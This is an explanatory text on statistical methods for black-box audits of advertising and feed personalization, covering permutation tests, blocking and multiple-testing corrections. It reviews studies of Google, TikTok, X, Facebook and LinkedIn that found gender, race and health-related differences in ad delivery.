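The simulated users in an experiment all use the same platform, so one browser's activity may change the ads that another receives. Statisticians also call this "interference", but it differs from interference between H and L, and "cross-unit effect" is a clearer name.

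Tschantz and colleagues looked for such effects directly. In each round of their test, a new browser visited car websites and then collected up to fifty text ads from the *Times of India* website. In half of the rounds, chosen at random, seven other browsers collected ads from the same page at the same time. The main browser received a greater variety of ads when it ran alone, and this happened in all four repetitions.

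| Repetition | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Different ads when alone | 37 | 46 | 58 | 57 |
| Different ads when in parallel | 25 | 33 | 47 | 52 |

The total number of ads was almost the same in both conditions, so the gap does not come from collecting more ads. Tschantz and colleagues chose not to report a significance test for the gap. They think anyone whose statistics assume that browsers don't affect each other must justify that assumption, and these results make it hard to defend.

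The permutation test does not need the browsers' ad counts to be independent. Suppose the advertiser in the worked example had paid for exactly 28 car ads, the total the eight browsers saw. Each ad that one browser receives then leaves one fewer for the rest, so the eight counts are not independent. But if the system ignores visits to car websites, something else determines which browsers get the ads, such as which browser requests an ad first. Each browser would then have received the same number of ads under all 70 assignments, so p is still 2/70.

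### What exactly does the test reject?

The experiment tests the hypothesis that changing the treatment of any browser, or of several at once, would not change any browser's ads. This is stronger than the hypothesis that a browser's treatment has no effect on that browser's own ads, so rejecting it establishes less.

The difference matters if, for example, a server stores its users' profiles in pairs and swaps the two profiles in each pair. Suppose the analyst happens to use the same pairs, and in each one she tosses a coin to decide which browser to set to female and which to male. All the female browsers then see the ads meant for men, and all the male browsers see the ads meant for women. With ten pairs there are 1,024 possible assignments, so the test can give a p-value as low as 1/1,024. Yet if she changed only one browser's setting and left its partner's alone, that browser's own ads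 would stay the same.

The analyst would be right to report a flow. The high input is the gender settings of all her simulated users together, the low output is all their ads together, and this server certainly uses the settings to choose the ads. But she would be wrong to tell an individual user that changing their own setting would change their ads.

The size of a difference can mislead for a similar reason. In the example with 28 ads, an advertiser who prefers visitors to car websites spends most of its budget on the treated browsers, which leaves fewer ads for the others. If none of the eight browsers had visited those sites, they might still have received all 28 ads between them. The difference of 3.5 ads per browser is evidence of a flow, but it does not measure how many extra car ads a person would see after visiting a car website.

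Statisticians call the hypothesis of no effect on anyone a sharp null hypothesis. *Improving Randomization Tests under Interference Based on Power Analysis* calls a hypothesis sharp if, assuming it is true, the results of the actual assignment are enough to work out the results of every other possible assignment. The permutation test needs this to fill in the results of the 69 assignments that did not happen. *A Graph-Theoretic Approach to Randomization Tests of Causal Effects Under General Interference* (2019) notes that the test is valid for the hypothesis of no treatment effect at all but fails for hypotheses that are not sharp, such as the hypothesis that treating one unit does not affect other units.

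The hypothesis that no browser affects another is not sharp, because it allows each browser's own setting to matter. *Causal Inference Under Network Interference* (Bhadra and Schweinberger, 2025) explains that each unit then has two possible results, one for each treatment. The experimenter has seen only one, so she cannot fill in what a browser set to female would have seen if set to male.

Bhadra and Schweinberger credit the statistician Peter Aronow with a way to test this hypothesis too. The analyst picks some units at random, without looking at their treatments, and calls them focal units. She compares the actual assignment only with others that leave the focal units' treatments unchanged, and her statistic uses only the focal units' results. If no unit affects another, those results would be the same under all these assignments, so the restricted hypothesis is sharp. *Exact P-values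 for Network Interference* (Athey, Eckles and Imbens, 2015) describes this as analysing an artificial experiment whose validity comes from the design of the original one.

For example, suppose an analyst has eight pairs of browsers, each pair sharing an internet connection, and sets each browser's gender by a separate coin toss. She picks one browser from each pair as the focal browser. The partners' genders could have come out in 2⁸ = 256 ways. If the server mixes up the profiles within each pair, every focal browser will see the ads meant for its partner's gender, and the p-value can be as low as 1/256. The test can detect only effects of the partners on the focal browsers, not the reverse.

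### Twenty runs and four statistics

The permutation test is valid with any statistic, but some statistics are much better than others at revealing a difference. Tschantz and colleagues compared several on the same data. In each of 20 runs, they ran ten browsers at once. Five, chosen at random, visited car websites while the others waited, and then all ten collected text ads from the *Times of India*. There are 252 ways to choose five browsers from ten, so p could not be less than 1/252, or about 0.004.

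They used three statistics with the permutation test:

- Cosine similarity compares how often each advertised web address appeared in the two groups. It gives the same value if the groups swap places, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/126.
- The keyword count is the number of ads that contain words such as "bmw", "car" or "limo" in the treated group, minus the number in the control group.
- Keyword presence records only whether each browser saw any such ad.

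They also ran a chi-square test, a standard test for tables of counts, on the numbers of ads with and without a keyword in each group. To check for false alarms, they repeated the 20 runs twice, once with no browser visiting car websites and once with all ten visiting them. Both groups had the same treatment in these repetitions, so a valid test should find a difference in at most about one run in 20. The table gives the number of runs with p below 0.05.

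| Statistic | Treated against untreated | Two untreated groups | Two treated groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Keyword count | 18 | 1 | 1 |
| Keyword presence | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Chi-square | 20 | 12 | 5 |

The chi-square test seems to do best in the first column, but it also gave a false alarm in 12 of the 20 runs where there was no difference. If its underlying false-alarm rate were 5%, the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a billion.

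The chi-square test treats every ad as a separate piece of evidence. Suppose each of ten browsers collects fifty ads, and the only car ads are twelve that go to a single browser in the treated group. The chi-square test compares 12 car ads out of 250 with 0 out of 250 and gives a p-value of about 0.0005. The permutation test gives 0.5, because the one unusual browser had an even chance of landing in either group. Permuting individual ads would repeat the chi-square test's mistake, because the script assigned treatments to browsers, not to individual ads.

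In the untreated runs, the other three statistics each gave one false alarm, all in the same run. The ten browsers collected only 138 ads in that run, compared with almost 500 normally, and 114 of them happened to go to one group. One false alarm in 20 runs is what we would expect with a threshold of 0.05, but 20 runs are too few to measure the rate accurately. The main reason to trust the permutation test is the mathematical argument for it, and these runs show that nothing went badly wrong in practice.

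The keyword-presence statistic detected no effect even when the treatment clearly had one, because it cannot distinguish a browser that sees one car ad from one that sees thirty. Tschantz and colleagues warn that the statistics may rank differently in other experiments and recommend running a pilot study to choose one.

### Comparing only browsers that ran together

Datta and colleagues could also run only ten browsers at once, which is too few to detect subtle effects. Running more browsers later in the day would add noise, because the ads change over time. They used blocking, an established technique in experimental design, to deal with this. The script treats each batch of ten browsers as a block and randomly assigns five to each treatment. The permutation test then swaps labels only between browsers in the same block.

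This can help a lot if, for example, four browsers run in the morning, when car ads are rare, and four in the afternoon, when they are common.

| Block | Treated | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Morning | 2, 3 | 0, 1 |
| Afternoon | 8, 9 | 6, 7 |

In each block the treated browsers have the two highest counts. There are six ways to choose two browsers from four, so there are 36 ways to assign both blocks. Only the actual assignment gives the treated browsers such a high total, so the p-value is 1/36, or about 0.028. If the analyst ignored the blocks and compared all 70 ways of choosing four browsers from eight, she would find 17 with a total at least as high, mostly because they put more of the afternoon browsers in the treated group. The p-value would then be 0.24. That calculation would be wrong because it includes assignments the script could not have made, such as three browsers from the afternoon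 and one from the morning.

The number of possible assignments grows very quickly with the number of blocks. Ten blocks of ten browsers have 252¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible assignments. AdFisher therefore randomly samples a million of them and counts how many give a statistic at least as large as the actual assignment's. To allow for sampling error, Datta and colleagues report the upper end of a 99% confidence interval for the p-value. If none of the million gives a statistic that large, the upper end is 0.0000053, which is the smallest p-value in their results.

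### Letting a classifier choose the statistic

Counting car ads works well when the analyst expects the treatment to affect car ads. But an analyst may not know what to look for, and a flow could affect ads with no obvious connection to the treatment. AdFisher uses machine learning to look for a difference and then tests whether that difference is real.

1. The tool divides the blocks into a training set and a test set. In a typical experiment with 100 blocks, 900 browsers are for training and the last 100 are for testing.
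2. It describes each browser by how many times each ad appeared, identifying an ad by its title and web address.
3. It trains a classifier on the first set to guess a browser's treatment from its ads. The classifier gives each ad a positive or negative weight, adds up the weights of the ads that a browser saw, and guesses one treatment if the total is positive and the other if it is negative.
4. It applies the classifier to the browsers in the test set. The test statistic is the number of correct guesses.
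5. A permutation test on the test set shows how often the classifier would do as well if the labels meant nothing.

The training and test sets must be separate because, with hundreds of different ads, some combination will distinguish almost any two groups of browsers by chance, and a classifier can find it. If there is no real difference between the groups, that combination will usually fail on new browsers, and the classifier should be right about half the time.

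The accuracy does not have to be high to be convincing. In two of Datta and colleagues' experiments with 100 blocks, accuracies of 59% and 62% gave p-values of 0.053 and 0.0075. The ads with the largest weights also show how the groups differed.

The disadvantage is that only a tenth of the browsers are left for the test, because the rest are used to choose the statistic. An analyst who already knows which ads to count can use all her browsers for the test, as Datta and colleagues did when they checked whether removing an interest in dating from the settings reduced the number of dating ads. The test set also comes last, so a classifier may have learned to recognise ads that have since stopped running. This makes a real difference harder to find, but it does not cause false alarms.

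### Correcting for many tests

Each test at the 0.05 threshold has up to a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no flow. An analyst who runs 20 independent tests on systems without any flow has up to a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. The same problem arises if she tries several statistics on one set of data and reports only the best result. Tschantz and colleagues say she should report all the results or correct for multiple testing.

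The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Datta and colleagues mostly use the Holm-Bonferroni method, a refinement that detects at least as many effects and still keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The analyst sorts her m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05/(m + 1 − k). She stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treats that result and all later ones as not significant.

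Suppose four experiments give these p-values:

| Position | p-value | Holm-Bonferroni threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.0125 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.015 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.030 | 0.025 | No |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.05 | No |

The simple Bonferroni correction would use 0.0125 for all four and accept only the first. With no correction, the analyst would have accepted three.

She also has to decide which tests to group together when correcting for multiple testing. Datta and colleagues ran 21 experiments and corrected separately for each property they studied. For example, their five experiments on gender discrimination formed one group. Each experiment had its own test data, which they analysed only once, except in the experiments on whether removing an interest reduced related ads. In those, they tested for both a decrease and an increase, and corrected for running two tests.

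Analysts counting their tests can easily overlook some choices, such as which website to use. Tschantz and colleagues first collected ads from Fox News, found no effects, and then turned to the *Times of India*. They advise other analysts to be selective about websites too, since one site is enough to show that a flow exists. This is safe if the analyst chooses the site in a pilot study and then collects new data for the test. If she runs the full test on six sites and reports only the one with the lowest p-value, she needs to correct for all six tests.

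## What have experiments on advertising systems found?

The first outside studies of Google's ads took a sound approach but used too few browsers. Later studies simulated thousands of users and found clear information flows, though several of the effects faded within weeks.

### Early studies with a handful of browsers

In *Challenges in Measuring Online Advertising Systems* (2010), Guha, Cheng and Francis looked for a way to compare ads that change constantly for no obvious reason. They used three browsers at a time, two that behaved identically and a third that differed in one respect, such as the interests its browsing suggested. For each browser, they counted how many page loads showed each advertised web address, then compared the counts using cosine similarity. If the identical browsers' counts were much more similar to each other than to the third browser's, the researchers concluded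 that the difference in behaviour had changed the ads.

The second identical browser measures the ordinary turnover of ads, which could be mistaken for an effect if only two browsers were compared. The method also doesn't require guessing in advance which ads will change. In one comparison, a profile that appeared to belong to a gay man received many more ads for nursing schools. Few people would have thought to look for that, and a man who clicked on such an ad would not realise that he might be revealing his sexuality to the school.

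But three browsers are too few to give a statistically significant result. If the treatment has no effect, the browser with the most unusual ads has a one in three chance of being the treated one, so the p-value can't be below 1/3. Tschantz and colleagues give 1/6, which counts all six orderings of the three browsers, but swapping the two untreated browsers doesn't change the comparison. Both figures are far above the usual threshold of 0.05. With three browsers in each group, the smallest possible p-value would have been 1/20.

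Wills and Tatar (2012) ran each browser through several sessions over a week. In each session, the browser searched for a word connected with some interest and then visited a different website that carried Google ads. They calculated the percentage of sessions with at least one ad containing a related keyword, leaving out ads that simply matched the page, and compared it with the percentage for browsers without the interest. They concluded that several interests affected the ads, and that the ads could change when Google's settings page did not.

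Wills and Tatar sensibly ran their study for a week, because Google can take more than a day to react to browsing. However, Datta and colleagues point out that the study was small and mostly manual, and had no statistical analysis. Wills and Tatar also decided by hand which ads matched the page and judged the difference between two percentages by eye.

### Names and arrest records

Sweeney (2013), in *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, used a statistical test. She had noticed that searching for some people's names produced ads suggesting that the person had been arrested, placed by Instant Checkmate, a company that sells public records. She took 63 first names that earlier research had linked to mostly black or mostly white babies and found 2,184 full names of real people with those first names. Between 24 September and 23 October 2012, she searched for each full name on Google and on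 the Reuters website, which also carried Google's ads. She cleared the browser's cookies before each search.

| Website | First names given mostly to | Instant Checkmate ads | Ads suggesting an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | Black babies | 488 | 291 (60%) |
| Reuters | White babies | 638 | 308 (48%) |
| Google | Black babies | 366 | 335 (92%) |
| Google | White babies | 66 | 53 (80%) |

A chi-square test gave a p-value below 0.001 for Reuters and below 0.01 for Google. (Elsewhere in the paper, Sweeney gives 544 as the number of Reuters ads containing the word "arrest", while the two groups here add up to 599.)

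The chi-square test is less of a problem for Sweeney's searches than for the car experiments, because each search returned at most one Instant Checkmate ad, while one browser in the car experiments could contribute dozens of ads. But the searches were not independent, because they shared about 60 first names and the ad wording varied a lot between names. On Reuters, 81% of the ads for people called Dustin mentioned an arrest, compared with 23% for people called Jill, although both names belong mostly to white people. The 1,126 Reuters ads are therefore weaker evidence about race than 1,126 ads for unrelated names would be.

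Sweeney also did not describe how she decided when to search for each name. She searched at different times and on different days, from several parts of the United States. She searched for 1,373 names by hand and the rest with an automated tool. If she had searched for most of the black-identifying names in the first two weeks, a change in Instant Checkmate's advertising halfway through the month could have produced the same difference. Tschantz and colleagues raise this concern, though they have no reason to think it affected the result. Searching for the names in random order would have removed the concern.

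The high input in this experiment was the name in the search box. Sweeney did not test whether Google used the race of the person searching.

### Gender and high-salary jobs

Datta and colleagues ran 21 AdFisher experiments in May and July 2014, assigning treatments at random in each. The experiments used 17,370 simulated users and collected over 600,000 ads. Five of them compared browsers with the gender setting on female to browsers with it on male.

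The experiment that found a difference used 1,000 simulated users in 100 blocks of ten. Each user set a gender, visited the 100 most popular employment websites according to the ranking service Alexa, and then collected ads from the *Times of India*. AdFisher's classifier used the ads to predict the gender setting of the 100 simulated users in the test set, with 93% accuracy.

The ads that most strongly indicated a male browser came from a career coaching service and had the titles "$200k+ Jobs - Execs Only" and "Find Next $200k+ Job". Google showed them 1,852 times to the male group and 318 times to the female group. The first title accounted for nearly all of these, reaching 402 of the 500 male browsers and 60 of the 500 female ones. Guessing "male" whenever this ad appeared and "female" otherwise would have been right 84% of the time. The classifier did better because other ads also differed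 between the groups. An ad for becoming a youth counsellor appeared 310 times in the male group and never in the female group, while Goodwill's hiring ad appeared 121 times in the female group and 39 times in the male group.

The other four experiments found no significant difference.

| Browsing before collecting ads | Source and month | Classifier accuracy | p-value before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
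| Employment sites | *Times of India*, May | 93% | 0.0000053 |
| Employment sites | *Guardian*, July | 57% | 0.12 |
| Employment sites and 10 popular sites | *Times of India*, July | 56% | 0.14 |
| Employment sites | *Times of India*, July | 55% | 0.20 |
| None | *Times of India*, May | 48% | 0.77 |

The first result remains significant after correction for five tests, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0000265. One significant result out of five is enough to show a flow. In May, the setting made a clear difference after the browsers had visited employment sites, but AdFisher detected no difference without those visits.

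The May result depended heavily on one advertiser. When Datta and colleagues repeated the experiment in July, the coaching ads appeared only 48 times, down from 2,170, and one of the two titles had disappeared. All 48 appearances were in male browsers, but the difference between the groups was no longer significant. Only 15 of the 500 male browsers saw the ad, so on average one or two of the 50 male browsers in the test set would have seen it.

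A narrower test might have found the effect in July. An analyst who decided after May to count only the coaching ads could have tested all 1,000 July browsers. If the gender setting made no difference, the chance that all 15 browsers that saw the ad would be set to male is at most 1 in 2¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. Datta and colleagues reported only the classifier's result and suggested that a longer experiment might have reached significance.

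They call the May result discrimination and personally consider it unjust, but they do not claim that Google broke any law or policy. They also could not tell whether Google, the advertiser or an interaction between the two caused it.

### Rehab ads and an opaque settings page

Eight other experiments tested whether Google's Ad Settings page shows users what affects their ads. Datta and colleagues call the page opaque if some browsing activity significantly changes the ads but does not change the page. This standard is deliberately extreme, since the page would not count as opaque if Google showed one interest on it while using a related one to choose ads.

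In May, 500 simulated users visited the top 100 websites about substance abuse while another 500 waited. Afterwards, the settings page listed no interests for any of the 1,000. But the classifier distinguished the two groups with 81% accuracy from their ads, mainly because of ads for the Watershed, a drug and alcohol rehabilitation centre. The users who visited the websites saw these ads 3,309 times according to the paper's text, or 3,409 times according to the sum of the rows in its table. The other group never saw them, or any other ad containing the word "rehab".

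This effect was much more stable than the gender effect. Datta and colleagues found it in three more experiments in July, and again only the treated browsers saw the Watershed's ads.

| Experiment | Classifier accuracy | Adjusted p-value | Watershed ads, treated group | Watershed ads, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Times of India*, May | 81% | 0.00004 | 3,409 | 0 |
| *Times of India*, July | 98% | 0.00004 | 2,395 | 0 |
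| *Times of India*, July, after 10 popular sites | 65% | 0.00003 | 1,624 | 0 |
| *Guardian*, July | 62% | 0.03 | 1,899 | 0 |

The Watershed's own website was one of the 100 that the treated browsers visited. Datta and colleagues suspect that the ads came from remarketing, in which a company advertises to people who have already visited its site. The result therefore does not show that Google had classified these users as people with a drug problem. Even if remarketing explains the ads, the page would still be opaque, because the visits affected the ads and the page did not show this.

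A similar experiment with websites about disabilities also found a significant difference in ads. The treated group saw 1,076 ads for a disability exhibition, with titles such as "Standing Wheelchairs", and the control group saw none. The settings page did change in this experiment, but the interests it listed had no direct connection with disability. Datta and colleagues count this as a failure of transparency, although the page was not opaque by their definition. Experiments with adult websites and with websites about mental disorders and infertility found no significant difference in ads.

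### Do the settings give users a choice?

The remaining eight experiments tested whether changing the settings affects the ads. Opting out of tracking clearly affected the ads shown to browsers that had visited car websites. In May, removing an interest in dating also had a clear effect. An ad titled "Are You Single?" appeared 2,433 times to browsers that kept the interest and 78 times to those that removed it.

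A difference in the ads does not by itself show that the setting does what a user wants, since removing an interest in dating could increase the number of dating ads. Three experiments in July therefore counted ads with keywords related to the interest. Removing the interest in dating reduced these ads from 109 to 34, with an adjusted p-value of 0.0456, just below the threshold. The two experiments on weight loss found no significant change.

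The weight loss results also show why correcting for multiple tests matters. In May, AdFisher was 60% accurate at distinguishing browsers that had removed this interest from those that had kept it (p = 0.041). Datta and colleagues describe this result as significant in their text and summary, but correcting for the five experiments in that group raises the p-value to 0.123.

### Why these are findings about 2014

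The permutation test compares browsers that ran at the same time, so its p-value applies to the system as it was during those hours. In the jobs experiment, those were 45 hours in May 2014. The test does not show that Google's ads depended on gender in the same way a month later, or that they do today.

Some results changed when the experiments were repeated. The coaching ads had almost vanished by July, while the rehab ads were still common. AdFisher's classifier detected the effect of removing the dating interest in May but not in July. The effect persisted, since the July experiment that counted keywords still found fewer dating ads. Datta and colleagues used different websites to create the interest in July, and the site they had used in May had stopped affecting the settings page by the time they published. Advertisers can end campaigns at any time, and Google can change its system without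 notice, so any claim about current ads needs a new experiment.

### Testing many inputs at once

AdFisher tests one difference between two groups, so it is slow at finding which of a thousand emails caused an ad. *XRay* (2014) describes a tool for this task. It creates several "shadow accounts", gives each one a different subset of a user's data, such as emails, and records the ads each account receives. If an ad appears consistently in the accounts that contain a particular email, the tool infers that the email triggered it.

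This needs few accounts. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 emails and 20 accounts, and tosses a coin to decide whether to put each email in each account. In the simplest case, an ad triggered by one email appears in every account that contains that email and in no others. Each of the other 999 emails has a 1 in 2²⁰ chance of being in exactly the same accounts, so the chance that at least one of them matches is about one in a thousand. With twice as many emails, she would need only one more account to keep that chance about the same. Real ads are less reliable, and an ad that appears in only some of the accounts containing the email that triggers it takes more accounts to trace.

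XRay gave no measure of confidence in any single finding. A year later, some of XRay's researchers addressed this weakness in *Sunlight* (Lecuyer, Spahn and colleagues). Like XRay, Sunlight places many inputs at random in a small number of accounts, but it divides the data into two parts, as AdFisher does. It uses the first part to generate hypotheses about which inputs affect which ads and, if necessary, restates them in a form people can understand. It then tests the hypotheses on the second part and corrects for the number of tests.

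The correction requires stronger evidence for each connection when the system suggests more of them. The simple Bonferroni threshold for each is 0.005 if the system suggests ten possible connections and 0.00005 if it suggests a thousand. Lecuyer and colleagues found that a method that suggests more true connections, but also more false ones, can confirm fewer true ones.

*Sunlight: Fine-grained Targeting Detection at Scale with Statistical Confidence* (2015) examined tens of thousands of ads in Gmail and on the web, and found significant evidence against two of Google's statements that it did not allow targeting on certain sensitive or prohibited topics. The method relies on each ad depending on only a few of the inputs, and on the service not trying to mislead the people testing it.

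### Likes, shares and phone prices on TikTok

More recent audits have moved from news websites to social media apps. *From Scroll to Sale* (Sabri, Mai and colleagues, 2026) used 56 automated TikTok accounts, which viewed 80,169 videos between 12 March and 25 April 2026. About 30% of the videos were ads.

Their first study tested whether the way a user interacts with videos affects the number of ads they see. It used 32 accounts, all on the same model of phone. Eight accounts only scrolled, while the others also liked, commented on or shared roughly one video in ten.

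| Interaction | Average share of videos that were ads | Range across the eight accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Scrolling only | 25.7% | 20.2% to 27.7% |
| Commenting | 25.9% | 20.7% to 30.5% |
| Liking | 30.8% | 24.5% to 36.6% |
| Sharing | 35.2% | 32.8% to 37.6% |

Every account that shared videos saw a higher proportion of ads than every account that only scrolled. Sabri and colleagues used a regression, which estimates each factor's effect while holding the others constant, and found that both liking and sharing significantly increased the number of ads.

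The difference for sharing is too consistent to be ordinary noise, but it is less certain that sharing caused it. Sabri and colleagues matched the accounts by age and name and ran them at the same time, but they do not describe assigning the interactions at random. They had also planned to test following other users, but dropped this after TikTok blocked the phone they were using for it. New accounts on that phone could not follow anyone either, so TikTok evidently stores something about the device. If one phone did all the sharing, its history might explain part of the difference. Shuffling the phones between interactions would have avoided this problem.

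The second study used a Pixel 3a ($80), a Pixel 8 ($499) and a Galaxy S26+ ($924) to stand in for users with different incomes. TikTok lets advertisers target people by the price of their phone, so it would not be surprising if price affected how many ads users saw. Ads made up 33.9% of the videos on the cheapest phones, 31.5% on the middle ones and 29.1% on the most expensive. But there were only eight accounts at each price, and the effect of price was not statistically significant (p = 0.115). The study also used only one model at each price, so even a significant result could have come from some other difference between the phones.

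Sabri and colleagues did find a significant effect of age, and report that accounts with a stated age of 26 received more ads than those with a stated age of 46. The averages in the second study agree, at 34.5% for the younger accounts and 28.4% for the older ones. However, the regression takes 26 as the reference age and gives a positive coefficient, which would mean that the older accounts received more ads, so one of the labels is probably wrong. The first study doesn't support the finding, because its older accounts had a slightly higher average, 29.9% compared with 28.9%.

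### Randomly assigned ages and locations on X

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) audited X in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. They assigned treatments at random, but studied the posts in users' feeds rather than the ads. They created 14 fictional people with different backgrounds and political views. A language model played each person. It read posts and decided whether to like them, follow their authors, read the replies or move on. The design gave each person 80 accounts, randomly divided between a baseline and three groups in which X received a different age, gender or location. The accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, just after the US presidential election.

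All the accounts for one fictional person used the same instructions to the language model, so the accounts of a 25-year-old and a 55-year-old could follow the same rules of behaviour. This separates what the platform is told about a user from how the user behaves, which is hard to do with real people.

Changing the age, gender or location had almost no detectable effect, on average across all 14 people, on the kinds of posts that X showed. But the effects differed significantly between people and sometimes went in opposite directions, so they partly cancelled out in the average. Morosini and colleagues found about twice as many significant effects on individual people as they would expect by chance, so roughly half of those effects could be false alarms, and we can't tell which ones from the count.

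## When a flow is found, who caused it and how?

The AdFisher experiment on ads for high-salary jobs tested Google, its advertisers and its other users as a single system, so it could not show which of them made the ads depend on the gender setting.

Suppose a coaching company and a shop want the same ad space, and the platform shows the ad with the higher score. The score is normally the amount the platform expects to earn from showing the ad, in cents. The table gives four hypothetical reasons men would see the coaching ad and women would see the shop's ad.

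| What depends on gender | Coaching ad: men | Coaching ad: women | Shop ad: men | Shop ad: women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The coaching company bids less for women | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The shop bids more for women | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| The platform expects fewer women to click the coaching ad | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| A programmer lowered the coaching ad's score for women | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In the third row, the coaching company pays a dollar per click, and the platform expects 3% of men and 1% of women to click. The analyst sees only the winning ads, which are the same in every row. More browsers would make her more certain that there is a flow, but would not help her choose between the rows.

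Finding out whether the platform alone has a flow would not settle who is responsible either. A platform that passes the gender setting to the companies and only compares their bids has noninterference, as in the earlier two-ad example. If the companies instead leave the same bids with the platform in advance, the platform looks up the gender itself and so has interference, even though the companies bid the same way in both cases.

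### Possible causes of the gender result

AdFisher's three developers and two colleagues examined the possible explanations for their result in a later paper, *Discrimination in Online Advertising* (Datta, Datta and colleagues, 2018). The ads came from the Barrett Group, a career coaching company. The simplest explanation is that the company asked Google to show them to men. Google's tools allowed this, and a small test suggested that Google's review process did not stop job ads targeted by gender.

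An advertiser could also target men indirectly. The researchers placed a housing ad aimed at people with interests more common among men. Google showed it more than 23,000 times in about a day, and 75% of those showings were to men.

These tests show only what an advertiser could have done. The Barrett Group denied targeting by gender and told a newspaper that it had looked for people over 45 with high pay and executive experience. Most executives are men, so those criteria could easily produce a mostly male audience among real users. But AdFisher's simulated users all browsed the same way, so Google could not have inferred from their browsing that the male ones were older or more senior. If Google relied on a link between gender and seniority, it must have learned that link from real people and then applied it to the simulated users.

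Google suggested another explanation: other advertisers may have paid more to reach women. In that case, the Barrett Group could have bid the same amount for everyone and still reached mostly men.

Earlier users' clicks are another possible cause. If men had clicked on the coaching ad more often than women, or women had preferred other ads, a system designed to increase Google's revenue might have learned to show the coaching ad to men. Sweeney also suggested that clicks might explain the arrest ads. The company behind them told her that it had given Google the same ad texts for groups of last names, so she thought people might have clicked on the arrest version more often after searching for names associated with black people.

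A programming error or interference by hackers could also have produced the difference. Datta and colleagues (2018) conclude that some combination of choices by advertisers and Google probably caused it, but that nobody can tell which combination without inside information.

### Visiting a website is not the same as having a trait

Even an analyst who knew which company was responsible might misunderstand what it was responding to. An experimenter cannot create people who differ only in gender or disability, so Datta and colleagues used settings and website visits as proxies. Their disability experiment therefore tested how Google responds to visits to disability websites, not how it treats disabled people. Many disabled people may never visit such sites, and some visitors might be carers, physiotherapists or students writing essays.

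The pages may also contain material on other subjects, such as medical equipment, charities or local news, and any of it could affect the browser's profile. The ads may result from remarketing, as AdFisher's rehab ads probably did, rather than from the pages' topic.

The analyst can test some of these possibilities by repeating the experiment without the advertiser's site. She could also divide the remaining sites at random into two lists and try each list on new browsers. If only one list changes the ads, a particular site on it is probably the cause. If both do, the sites' shared topic is a better explanation.

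### Buying ads instead of receiving them

An analyst can rule out several causes by becoming an advertiser. She writes the targeting instructions and sets the budget herself, so she knows the instructions do not mention gender. The input she varies is now the content of the ad, and the output is the platform's report on who saw it. The people in that report are real, so she no longer needs to use websites as proxies for their traits.

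Ali, Korolova and colleagues used this approach on Facebook in *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), spending over $8,500 on ads. They first ran identical ads with daily budgets between $1 and $50. The audience was more than 55% male for the smallest budgets and less than 45% male for the largest. This fits the idea that women cost more to reach, so an advertiser with a small budget loses more of the auctions for them. Budget can therefore change the audience even when the content and targeting stay the same.

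Next, they kept the budget fixed and compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics. Both ads ran at the same time and neither targeted a gender, but the bodybuilding ad's audience was over 75% male and the cosmetics ad's was over 90% female. Most of the difference came from the picture. With blank images and no text, the audiences were 48% male for bodybuilding and 40% for cosmetics. Adding text changed little, but adding the pictures restored the large difference.

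Users' reactions to these particular ads probably did not cause the difference, because it was present from the start. When Ali and colleagues swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours, the gender proportions reversed within an hour, although men and women clicked at about the same rates as before.

To test this further, they made five stereotypically masculine pictures and five stereotypically feminine ones almost completely transparent, so that people saw only a white square. Among US users in general, the masculine pictures still reached an audience that was 58% male, compared with 44% for the feminine ones. People could not have reacted to a difference they couldn't see, so Facebook's software must have used the image data to choose the audience. Earlier clicks may still have played a role, since the software may have learned from how people had responded to other pictures.

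Facebook does not report its users' race, so Ali and colleagues used voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They uploaded a list of only white voters from some parts of the state and only Black voters from others, so Facebook's report on where people saw the ad indicated their race. In the housing experiment they also swapped the regions, to check that location was not causing the difference.

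Ads for eleven kinds of job ran with the same target audience and budget. The lumber ads reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white in the most extreme case, the supermarket cashier ads reached one that was 85% female, and the taxi ads reached one that was 75% Black. The audiences for housing ads ranged from about 51% to over 72% Black.

Rival bids alone can't explain these differences, because all the job ads competed with the same rivals for the same people. But rivals may affect the size of a difference. If nobody else had wanted to reach women that day, even an ad that Facebook considered less relevant to them might have won many auctions.

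### Separating qualifications from other causes

A platform could argue that some of these results arose because more men are qualified for lumber jobs. *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) addressed this by comparing ads for similar jobs at companies with different workforces. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes similar skills to delivering groceries for Instacart, but 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The other pairs were software engineers at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales staff at a car dealer and a jeweller. Each pair of ads ran on Facebook and LinkedIn with three different audiences.

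On Facebook, all nine comparisons showed a significant gender difference. In all six involving drivers and engineers, the ad for the company with more women reached relatively more women. On LinkedIn, eight of nine comparisons showed no significant difference, and the ninth was barely significant. Nine independent tests at the 0.05 level have a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive.

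Imana and colleagues note that the significance test assumes each person who saw an ad is an independent piece of evidence, and that only the platform could check this. Facebook's system may learn from early clicks, so a few chance events could influence thousands of later decisions. The agreement between repetitions is more convincing, because all six comparisons went in the predicted direction. If the ads' content had made no difference, each would have had an even chance of doing so, and the chance of all six doing so would be 1 in 64.

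The advertiser's stated goal could also have contributed to the skew. Imana and colleagues first asked Facebook to find people likely to take an action such as applying, then to reach as many people as possible. The gender gaps shrank, but at least two of the three comparisons for each job were still significant. This suggests that the advertiser's goal increases the skew but does not fully explain it.

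The design controls for qualifications but not for interest. Women may have been more likely to want the Instacart job, and Facebook may have predicted this correctly. Facebook may have based the prediction on previous visits to Instacart's website without using gender directly.

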